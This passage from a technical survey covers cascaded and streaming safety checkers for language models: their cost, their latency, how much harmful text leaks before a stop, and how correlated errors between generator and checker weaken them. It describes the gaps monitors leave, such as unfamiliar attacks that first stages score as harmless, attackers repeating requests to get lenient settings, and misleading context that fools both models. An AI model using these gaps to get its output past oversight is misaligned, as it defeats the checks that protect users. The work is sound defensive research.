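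Averaging helps because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Averaging may also explain part of the rise in the flag rate from 0.036% to 0.050%, although the change of generator could have caused it too. That rise would mean 1,400 more interruptions a day on 10 million daily exchanges. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less often in the production system than in any of the earlier designs, so saving computation doesn't seem to have made the system less safe.

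### Google's two thresholds

For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used the two-threshold rule to send prompts that the probe was unsure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to act as a checker. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. They measured error as a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. This error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. When the cascade deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

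These figures don't quite fit the cost formula. Deferring 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth of what it costs to send everything to Flash. An appendix gives the share deferred as about 3%, which would reduce the cost to about a thirty-third. Prompt length could explain the remaining difference, since some test prompts were close to a million tokens long and the cascade may have deferred mostly short ones.

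A cascade of the probe and Flash can beat Flash alone because the probe does better on some kinds of prompt, even though Flash has the lower error overall.

| Error rate on test data | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses on attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

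Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives confident scores to 900 of 1,000 prompts and uncertain scores to the other 100. On the 900, the probe makes 9 errors and Flash would make 18. On the 100, the probe would make 30 errors and Flash makes 10. The probe alone makes 39 errors and Flash alone makes 28, while the cascade, which sends only those 100 to Flash, makes 9 + 10 = 19. If the operator widens the band of uncertain scores, the cascade starts to defer prompts that the probe classifies more accurately than Flash does, and the errors rise from 19 towards 28. Kramár and colleagues found this pattern, with error falling as they deferred more prompts, reaching a minimum, and then rising.

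The search for the best pair of thresholds starts with every prompt deferred to Flash. It then returns prompts to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per Flash call saved. Some steps reduce the error. The search treats the two ends separately, so the band of deferred scores need not be centred on the probe's usual threshold. This matters when false alarms and misses are not equally harmful.

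If the budget falls between two settings, the operator can apply one setting to a random share of traffic and the other to the rest. Kramár and colleagues warn that this may be unwise in a safety system, because an attacker could repeat a request until it got the more lenient setting. The setting with the lowest error never requires this random assignment.

Flash worked better as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave a lower error at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. With the same instructions, Pro raised slightly fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts but missed 16.0% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash.

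The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings tested. The researchers also chose the best setting from a curve drawn from test data, which may slightly overstate its accuracy. There is much stronger evidence that the cascade comes close to Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the computing cost.

Two features of the test limit how far its results generalize. More than a third of the test prompts were attacks, so the probe could defer a quite different share of live traffic. The cascade also judged only prompts. The probe's score may be confident after the first sentence of an answer and uncertain by the fifth, so an operator can't assume that the same thresholds or savings would carry over to answers.

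### First stages on ordinary processors

A probe needs access to the generator's activations, which many developers don't have. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested first stages that need neither activations nor GPUs, the specialised chips that run language models. Their cascade, GuardChain, begins with a filter that looks for fixed text patterns. A classifier based mainly on word and character frequencies then runs on an ordinary processor. Prompts that the classifier scores near the middle of its range go to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU.

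The frequency-based classifier costs $2.77 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for Mamba, $13.54 for a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters, and $0.17 for the simplest frequency-based classifier. When the attacks came from the same sources as the training data, the $2.77 classifier caught 95.9% of them and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts. That false-alarm rate is far too high for a final verdict but acceptable for a first stage.

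Adding the pattern filter cut the average time per prompt from 49 to 32 milliseconds but lowered F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.968 to 0.909. The filter settled 18% of prompts by itself, and later stages could not correct its mistakes. Adding Mamba at the end raised F1 only to 0.911.

The cascade did much worse on 3,196 attacks from sources absent from the frequency-based classifier's training data. The first two stages missed 2,307 of them. Adding Mamba caught 397 of those, leaving 1,910 undetected, or 60% of the total. Run alone on the same attacks, Mamba missed only 2.5%. The cascade escalates only inputs with uncertain scores. Because the frequency-based classifier gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data, it scored most of these attacks as clearly harmless, so the later stages never checked them.

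Majhi and colleagues used the same trained copy of Mamba for every test, so it may have been trained on the kinds of attack that were meant to be unfamiliar. That would make Mamba's own result look too good, but the first stage still failed to pass those attacks on to it.

The saving was also smaller than the researchers estimated. They put the cost of the cascade on unfamiliar attacks at $3.58 per million prompts, about half the cost of Mamba alone. This omits the cost of running the frequency-based classifier on the 20.3% of prompts that it escalated. Including it gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, which is 39% less than Mamba alone.

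On a separate task, detecting toxic language, the first stage failed the break-even condition. The researchers kept the same band of unsure scores, although the classifier's best threshold for this task was much lower, and 99.5% of the text went on to Mamba. At the same prices, the cascade would cost about $9.54 per million, 40% more than Mamba alone. Operators should therefore set the band separately for each kind of harm.

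GuardChain classifies only English prompts, and 55% of the prompts in the main test were attacks. Its escalation rates and accuracy don't carry over directly to live traffic, where attacks are rare, or to generated answers.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) found the same weakness in detecting attacks on websites. A first stage sent a language model the 20% of web requests it ranked as most suspicious. The language model alone escalated 99% of the attacks in one family that was absent from the training data. The cascade escalated 19% of them when the first stage was a simple model of short text sequences, and 79% when it was ModernBERT, a small language model.

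The best first stage in that study was a set of rules, not trained on attacks, that ranked requests by how unusual they were. With it, the cascade escalated at least 89% of the attacks in every unfamiliar family, but only 73% of recently discovered exploits, compared with 98% for the language model alone. It escalated only 29% of exploits that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic.

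## Checking text while the user is reading it

Most chat products display text as the generator writes it, so the operator must decide how long the user should wait for the checker. The system can hold the whole answer until it has been checked, release it in pieces as the checker clears them, or show every token immediately and run the checker in parallel. Holding text back slows the product, while showing it immediately lets some harmful text reach the user before the checker flags it.

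### What holding text back costs in seconds

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for these delays. Its checker, also called SentGuard, is fine-tuned from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It judges the answer so far at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which makes the pieces about ten tokens long. Meanwhile, the generator writes the next piece out of the user's sight.

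Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of pieces, D the time one check takes, and v the generator's speed in tokens per second. Writing the answer takes N/v seconds. The user has the complete answer after

- N/v + D, if the checker reads it once at the end;
- N/v + M × D, if the generator stops and waits for every check;
- N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, if each check runs while the generator writes the next piece.

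Here Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v)) is how much longer, if at all, it takes to check a piece than to write one. The last D is the time to check the final piece, which can't overlap with writing because no more text follows.

The average answer in the test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The table applies the formulas at two speeds and leaves out the time needed to read the prompt.

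| Method | First text, 50 tokens/s | Full answer, 50 tokens/s | First text, 500 tokens/s | Full answer, 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check once at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Stop writing for every check | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.06 s | 0.90 s |
| Check while writing the next piece | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.06 s | 0.60 s |
| Show at once, check in parallel | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 0.002 s | 0.32 s |

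At 50 tokens a second, a piece takes 200 milliseconds to write and 36 milliseconds to check, so Δ is zero. If the model writes the next piece while the previous one is being checked, the full answer arrives as early as it would with a single check at the end, and the user starts reading three seconds sooner.

At 500 tokens a second, the generator writes each piece in 20 milliseconds, and the checker falls 16 milliseconds further behind with each one. Over 16 pieces this adds a quarter of a second, which few people would notice, but the lag grows with the length of the answer. The generator would finish a 6,000-token answer in 12 seconds, but the user wouldn't get the last piece until 21.6 seconds.

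Checking larger pieces can remove the lag. A 20-token piece takes 40 milliseconds to write, so if a check still takes 36 milliseconds, it finishes before the next piece is ready. The first text then appears after 76 milliseconds instead of 56. With ten-token pieces, the checker starts to fall behind when the model writes about 280 tokens a second.

Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying finished answers. On a live service, the first check could take much longer than 36 milliseconds because the checker has to read the prompt first. Prompts in Anthropic's sample from Claude.ai averaged about 19,300 tokens, whereas SentGuard's training examples were at most 2,048. An operator can hide much of this delay by having the checker read the prompt at the same time as the generator.

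Frequent checks also use more compute unless the checker stores its earlier work. Suppose it checks a 160-token answer every 10 tokens and starts over each time. It reads 10 tokens of the answer, then 20, and so on up to 160, for a total of 1,360 tokens instead of 160. It also reads the prompt 16 times.

Yu and colleagues also count the tokens saved by stopping early as a benefit, about 450 per harmful answer on one benchmark. On live traffic this saving is negligible, so the reason to stop early is to limit what the user sees. A service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, would save at most 45,000 tokens out of roughly 6 billion.

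### Leakage, in tokens and in usable content

Leakage is the harmful text that reaches the user before the checker stops the answer. Suppose the harmful part begins after token h, the system stops the answer at token s, and it always holds back the latest b tokens. The leakage is then

max(0, s − b − h) tokens.

If a response turns harmful after token 100 and the system stops it at token 180, the user sees 80 harmful tokens when the system holds nothing back, 30 when it holds back 50 tokens, and none when it holds back 80. Holding back b tokens delays the first text by b/v seconds, where v is the generation speed in tokens per second. For 80 tokens, the delay is 1.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second and 0.16 seconds at 500. A faster generator is harder for the checker to keep up with, but it shortens this delay.

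In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how early a checker can stop an answer. Their Streaming Content Monitor scores every token as it arrives. It reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) above 0.95 and stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 97.9%, compared with 98.2% for a classifier of the same size that read complete answers.

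If the monitor stops a 1,000-token answer at the average point of 18%, the generator has already written 180 tokens. The user has seen them all unless the system held them back, which would delay the first text by 3.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and just over 80% within the first 30%, so in nearly a fifth of cases a user could have read more than 300 tokens of a 1,000-token answer.

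Percentages can mislead because the stopping point need not depend on the answer's length. The harmful answers in Li and colleagues' data averaged about 416 words, so 18% of one is about 75 words. SentGuard stopped after 27% of the answer on the benchmark with the shortest answers and 5% on the one with the longest, but the savings Yu and colleagues report imply roughly 16 to 23 tokens on every benchmark. Most of the harmful answers in these benchmarks seem to turn harmful almost immediately. If an answer turns harmful at token 600, the checker would have to predict the harm to stop the answer after 18%.

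The number of tokens shown is also a poor measure of how much help the user received. In a long technical procedure, 80 tokens may cover less than one step out of ten. But a stranger's phone number takes only a few tokens, and an expert may need only one missing figure. A user who can ask again may also collect the rest. A better measure would grade only the text shown before the stop, using the same criteria as for a complete answer.

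Published results often don't account for how much the user read before the checker flagged the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks, they graded the harm in the complete answer but counted an attack as blocked if the checker flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. An answer flagged at its last sentence would count as blocked even if the user had read everything before it.

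A cascade can limit leakage without delaying everyone if it pauses only the answers that its first stage escalates, as OpenAI's does. Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5% of exchanges, once each, and the second check takes one second. The other 94.5% have no delay, and the average delay across all exchanges is 0.055 seconds. If the text kept streaming during the check, a generator writing 50 tokens a second would show the user 50 more tokens of each answer that the first stage found suspicious.

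### Why unfinished text is hard to judge

A harmful answer can begin with the same sentences as a harmless one. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains why poaching is illegal and harms local communities, then turns with "However" to a guide for people determined to do it anyway. A checker that flags the opening will also stop honest articles that begin the same way, but if it waits for the guide to start, the user will see some of it.

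Checking the same answer many times gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the system would wrongly stop about 0.8% of harmless answers. With a check at each of 1,000 tokens, it would stop 39%. The true rate is lower because successive checks read nearly the same text, so their errors are strongly correlated. But an operator who sets the threshold on complete answers can still expect a higher false-alarm rate on a stream.

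Ordinary checkers can raise many more false alarms on partial answers than on complete ones. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team that judges complete answers, on their own benchmark of answers with written-out reasoning. It had an F1 of 95.3% on the complete answers. When they gave it each answer piece by piece, it flagged at least one unfinished version of 45% of the harmless answers. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with a 7-billion-parameter classifier, whose false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% on complete answers to 36.8% on partial ones.

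Training on unfinished text reduces the problem. SentGuard's training data included answers cut off at various points. Harmful answers were labelled safe if cut before the first harmful sentence and unsafe if cut after it. These examples raised the share of harmful answers caught within two pieces from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% within two pieces and flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point. The 7.4% rate is far below 45%, but still about 150 times the flag rate of Anthropic's cascade on live traffic. SentGuard's rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the benchmarks contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and every "uncertain" verdict had to count as a flag.

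Li and colleagues went further and labelled individual words. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and every noun, verb and adjective in them then counted as harmful. These labels are crude, since they treat ordinary words such as "water" as harmful if they appear in the wrong sentence. The training therefore also uses a label for the whole answer and penalises contradictions between the two levels. If c_hol is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful and c_tok is the highest probability for any single token, the penalty is

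−log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok).

If the monitor gives the whole answer a probability of 0.9 but no token more than 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If at least one token also gets 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Without this penalty, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 97.9% to 92.5%.

The monitor stops the generator only after it has classified k tokens as harmful, so that one odd word doesn't end an answer. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered recall from about 99% to 91% and let more harmful words through.

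The count of harmful tokens never resets, so wrongly marked tokens could add up and stop a long, harmless answer. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one harmless token in 1,000, independently, and k is 10. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have about a one in nine million chance of being stopped, but one of 20,000 tokens would almost certainly be stopped. Averaging over recent tokens avoids this accumulation.

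### Averaging and weighting in Anthropic's probe

Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads the generator's activations, averages its raw scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one unusual word scores 12. That word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average of the 16 scores is −1.125, which gives about 25%.

Averaging makes the probe slower to react to real harm. If the scores change from −2 to 4 and stay there, a 16-token average takes six tokens to rise above zero and 11 to reach 2, so a higher threshold lets more harmful text reach the user. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a moving average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, so it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

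Another difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening, but one later turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe to classify the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and the best compromise is to predict a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening. On live traffic, a probe trained this way would treat almost everything as possibly harmful.

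Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe already suspects harm. If z_t is the averaged score at token t, the weight of that token in the training loss is

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens s that count towards the loss, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They used τ = 1.

For example, a harmful exchange might begin with 100 harmless tokens that each score −4, followed by 20 harmful tokens that each score 3. With equal weights, the opening would account for over 99% of the loss, so training would push the probe to classify it as harmful. The formula gives the opening less than 0.5% of the total weight, so the probe can keep classifying it as harmless with almost no penalty.

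In a harmless exchange, the same formula penalises false alarms heavily. If 119 positions score −4 and one scores 3, that one receives 90% of the weight. This suits a streaming checker, because a single flag is enough to stop everything that follows. The researchers didn't give more weight to all confident scores, because that would have penalised the probe for confidently calling the opening of an exchange harmless before anything harmful had appeared.

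In tests on recorded attacks, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The comparison held the refusal rate on ordinary conversations fixed, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more conversations indiscriminately.

### Predicting where an answer is going

Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version, which gives a verdict at every token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's developers trained this version to find the earliest token at which an answer has become unsafe. To reduce false alarms, it counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

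Kavumba and colleagues object that exact boundaries are expensive to label and that the labels depend on how a particular model divides text into tokens. Their own checker, StreamGuard, instead estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For an unfinished answer y to a prompt x, the target is

V(x, y) = the average of O(x, y + continuation) over plausible continuations,

where O is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the completed answer. To estimate this average, the researchers had four open models each write four continuations and a complete-answer version of Qwen3Guard score all 16. If the judge gives 12 of them a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful. All of this happens during training, so the finished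 checker produces its estimate in a single pass.

They compared the two approaches on 813 unsafe answers, using models with 8 billion parameters.

| Outcome | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard's streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on a separate set of harmless answers | 4.5% | 4.6% |

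StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and the Qwen model about 64, with almost the same false-alarm rate. This is a modest improvement on a weak test of prediction. In 91% of the answers, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the checker rarely had to predict unsafe content from a harmless opening. A flag at the end of an unsafe sentence also counted as on time, although a user who saw each token immediately would already have read the sentence.

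The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. If they comply more readily than the deployed generator, the checker will stop answers that would have ended in a refusal. Using only the smaller Llama model raised on-time flags to 93.8% and false alarms to 5.2%. With only the smaller Qwen model, on-time flags fell to 85.9% and false alarms were 4.4%. An operator should therefore include continuations from the generator it runs, if it has the resources to produce them. Using the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms to 6.8%.

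Checkers can run fast enough that speed is not the main obstacle. Those that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than an 8-billion-parameter generator needed to write its next token. Even a generator of that size could therefore wait for each token to be checked, though its output would be noticeably slower.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, SentGuard performed better than Qwen's streaming version. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 89% of harmful answers within two pieces and the Qwen model caught 53%, with false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.0% respectively. The gap was much smaller on Safe-RLHF, another public benchmark, where SentGuard caught 98% and the Qwen model 92%, both with false-alarm rates of about 15%. SentGuard's lead was largest on a benchmark that its developers built with the same method as its training data, so that result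 is weaker evidence.

### Streaming modes at the cloud providers

Companies that rent a model from a cloud provider usually choose between ready-made settings. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two for its Azure OpenAI service. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, filters it and releases it in pieces. With the "Asynchronous Filter", the service sends every token immediately, and Microsoft promises to report a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

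Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offers a similar choice, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default synchronous mode scans each piece of the response before sending it. The asynchronous mode sends pieces immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem, with no stated limit on how much may reach the user first.

Portkey, which sits between a developer's application and the model, checks streamed answers even later, after the stream has ended. It then reports the results but does not automatically reject the answer, retry or fall back to another model, as it can when the answer isn't streamed. A developer who turns on streaming to make an application feel faster could therefore turn off enforcement without noticing.

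| Setting | What the user receives | Harmful text that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | Checked pieces | What the filter misses |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | Each token immediately | What the filter misses, plus up to about 1,000 characters |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | Checked pieces | What the filter misses |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Each piece immediately | What the filter misses, plus everything sent before the scan finishes |
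| Portkey, output checks on a stream | The whole answer | All of it, unless the developer's own program intervenes |

Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. It first planned to offer the asynchronous filter only to customers it had approved to modify their filters, but any customer can now turn it on. Doing so moves some of the legal risk to the customer, because Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flags after the user has received it.

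AWS can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces a name or account number before the user sees it, so the service has to hold the text back. It also has to hold text back to prevent any harm that fits into a few words, such as a password or an insult. If the harm comes from a long, detailed procedure, a short leak matters less, and an operator has a better case for showing text immediately.

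Operators who choose to release text in checked pieces may also have to choose the size of the pieces. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for another intermediary product, gives the example of a 50-token buffer. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits at least a second for the first text, and a 1,000-token answer needs 20 checks. A ten-token buffer cuts the minimum wait to a fifth of a second but needs 100 checks, each with less new text to judge. If the provider charges per check, checking the answer costs five times as much with the smaller buffer.

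### Taking text back

Microsoft advises customers who use the asynchronous filter to redact text that their application has already displayed. In an example from its documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". When the signal to stop arrives, the service has checked only the first 65 characters but has sent text up to character 1,056. The application then has to remove nearly 1,000 characters from the screen.

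Removing text that is already on the screen may protect a child, or someone who came across disturbing material by accident. It does little to stop a person who wanted the answer, because they can photograph the screen or use a program that saves every token as it arrives. Removal also works only if the operator controls the application that displays the text. When a developer uses the API, the developer controls the application and may ignore the signal to remove the text.

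For a harmless user, a retraction can be more confusing than a refusal, because a useful answer disappears while they are reading it. The application should at least explain what happened. It should also remove the retracted text from the conversation history, or the generator may continue from it in the next answer.

Retraction is much more reliable before the text is displayed. In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that always holds back the latest tokens while a small classifier reads the generator's activations. If the classifier's average score over recent tokens passes a threshold, the system discards the held tokens and instructs the generator to repair its answer. The generator then continues from the last words the user saw, so the user notices only a short pause.

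Fu and colleagues tested the system on leaks of private information. Four open models correctly guessed personal attributes from people's comments 45% of the time on average without a defence, and 3% of the time with the system. Scores on a general conversation benchmark barely changed, and the researchers report increases of 2% in overhead and 8% in latency. For most of the models, the classifier reacted within ten tokens, so a small buffer was enough. Fu and colleagues did not test dangerous technical advice, which may take longer to recognise than a home address.

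### Tool calls

Besides writing text, an AI agent calls tools that can delete a file, send an email or make a payment. An application can't undo these actions by clearing the screen. Even a web search may send private data to another company in its query.

A tool call is easier to hold back than an answer, because nobody is reading it as the generator writes it and the program can't carry it out until it is complete. The checker can therefore judge the whole call rather than unfinished text, and the only drawback is the delay while it does so.

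That time adds up over a long task. In the *SilentCall* study, the fast classifier took 4 milliseconds per call, and a check that included a language model took 520. For an agent that makes 200 calls, the classifier alone would add 0.8 seconds, while having the language model review every call would bring the total to 104 seconds. If the classifier sent only a sixth of the calls to the language model, the total would be about 18 seconds, which is acceptable in a job that takes several minutes.

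An operator can save more time by running some checks while the agent works. Reading a local file usually has no outside effect, so the agent can read it during the check, provided the system blocks the next outgoing action until the verdict arrives. Payments, deletions and messages should wait for their own check. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which the company's guardrails can scan for risks, but the guardrails for agents are still in preview. A company that deploys agents should therefore test whether the guardrail stops a call before it runs, since a report that arrives afterwards can only help repair the damage.

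## Finding and reducing the errors that generator and checker share

A checker that is fast enough to stop a harmful answer can still fail to recognise it as harmful. It may be worst at recognising harmful answers from the generator it checks, because whatever led the generator to write them can also mislead the checker.

Suppose the generator wrongly complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the checker would miss 10% of harmful answers to the same requests. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. For failures that may be related, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula

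P(both fail) = p_g × p_c + ρ × √(p_g(1 − p_g) × p_c(1 − p_c)).

Here p_g and p_c are the failure rates of the generator and the checker. The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so with a correlation of 0.3 the generator and checker both fail 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time.

| Correlation | Both fail | Checker's miss rate when the generator has failed |
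|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column is the figure to measure. As with the product rule for cascades, each stage's error rate must be measured on the cases that reach it. Multiplying the checker's miss rate on those cases by the generator's failure rate gives the share of harmful requests that succeed, even if the two stages' errors are correlated. The operator can measure the miss rate by running the checker on harmful answers from its own generator and counting the misses. If the checker misses 37 of 100 such answers, the true rate is probably between 28% and 47%, so even a small sample can rule out a miss rate of 10%.

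A correlation is harder to interpret because its maximum depends on the two failure rates. If the checker misses 1% of harmful answers overall, the correlation can't exceed about 0.3, even when every miss falls on a generator failure. At that maximum, the checker misses 10% of generator failures, while in the table the same correlation corresponds to a 37% miss rate.

### Why both fail on the same cases

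Language models learn from much of the same text. If that text contains little about a hazard, the generator and the checker may both fail to recognise it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of transliterated Telugu: if the classifier that reads prompts can't parse it, the one that reads answers probably can't either, and miss rates measured in English are weak evidence of the product's safety in India.

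A generator and checker share more errors when they have weights in common. A checker that is a copy of the generator, or is fine-tuned from the same base model, starts with the same gaps and the same associations between words and danger.

The generator and checker may also make the same error because they read the same misleading context. For example, a prompt might include a long, false account of the user running a licensed laboratory. An exchange classifier reads the same account, so it may be misled in the same way as the generator. A model may also be more likely to approve text that it wrote itself, even when nothing in the prompt is misleading.

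Some cases are hard enough that even two checkers with nothing in common tend to miss them. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around small open models with 100 harmful requests. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, a guard model, the average correlation between failures was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. They attacked each safeguard separately, so these correlations show which requests were vulnerable, not whether two safeguards missed the same text, and they don't belong in the formula. They still suggest that replacing one checker with another may help less than an operator hopes.

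The generator and checker can share errors of knowledge or errors of judgment. In an error of knowledge, neither model recognises the harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. In an error of judgment, both models would recognise the harm if it were presented plainly, but the context leads both to treat it as acceptable.

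An operator can often find out why the checker missed a bad answer by showing it the answer without the prompt. If the checker now flags the answer, the prompt probably misled it. If it still passes an answer that makes sense without the prompt, it probably lacks the knowledge to spot the problem, and the operator needs better training data or a specialist model.

Rewriting the checker's instructions may not be enough for either kind of error. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their built-in assumptions.

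### Another developer's model

Buying the checker from a different company may reduce shared errors less than expected, because language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models on about 12,000 from another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

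On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the researchers accounted for both factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

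These percentages can't go into the formula either. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong option, but a checker that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" has only one wrong option in each case. A cascade's safety depends on whether both models are wrong about the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes this into account:

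κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ measures how far two models' agreement exceeds that of independent models with the same accuracies, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, κ between models of similar accuracy from different developers rose with their accuracy.

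Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, though the Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will accept the wrong answers that follow from them.

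Both studies used questions with known answers, and Kim and colleagues also used résumés, so neither study shows how often models share errors about safety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers for 400 general pairs and 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56 on the general pairs and 0.60 on the safety pairs.

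On the safety pairs, the three judges were right about 71% of the time. If two judges each err in 29% of cases with a correlation of 0.6, the formula predicts that both err in about 21%, so the second judge repeats about 72% of the first one's errors. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a correlation of only 0.32 on the same pairs, so choosing judges from different developers didn't guarantee more independent errors.

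Faulty reference labels may account for some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels and found little change, but they used weaker judges, which make many errors of their own. The three frontier judges erred on only about 8% of the general pairs, so a few wrong labels could affect their measured correlation much more. The judges were also choosing between two answers, which is a different task from flagging a harmful one.

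Mixing strong and weak judges worked better. On general pairs, the error correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model averaged only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues convert n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). On the safety pairs, the three frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five small models to a group of six frontier models raised the equivalent number from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the group's majority vote on safety from 67% to 71%. On general pairs, however, the three strongest judges voting alone beat the mixed group, because independence helps less when the added judges make many errors.

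### Judging in a fresh context

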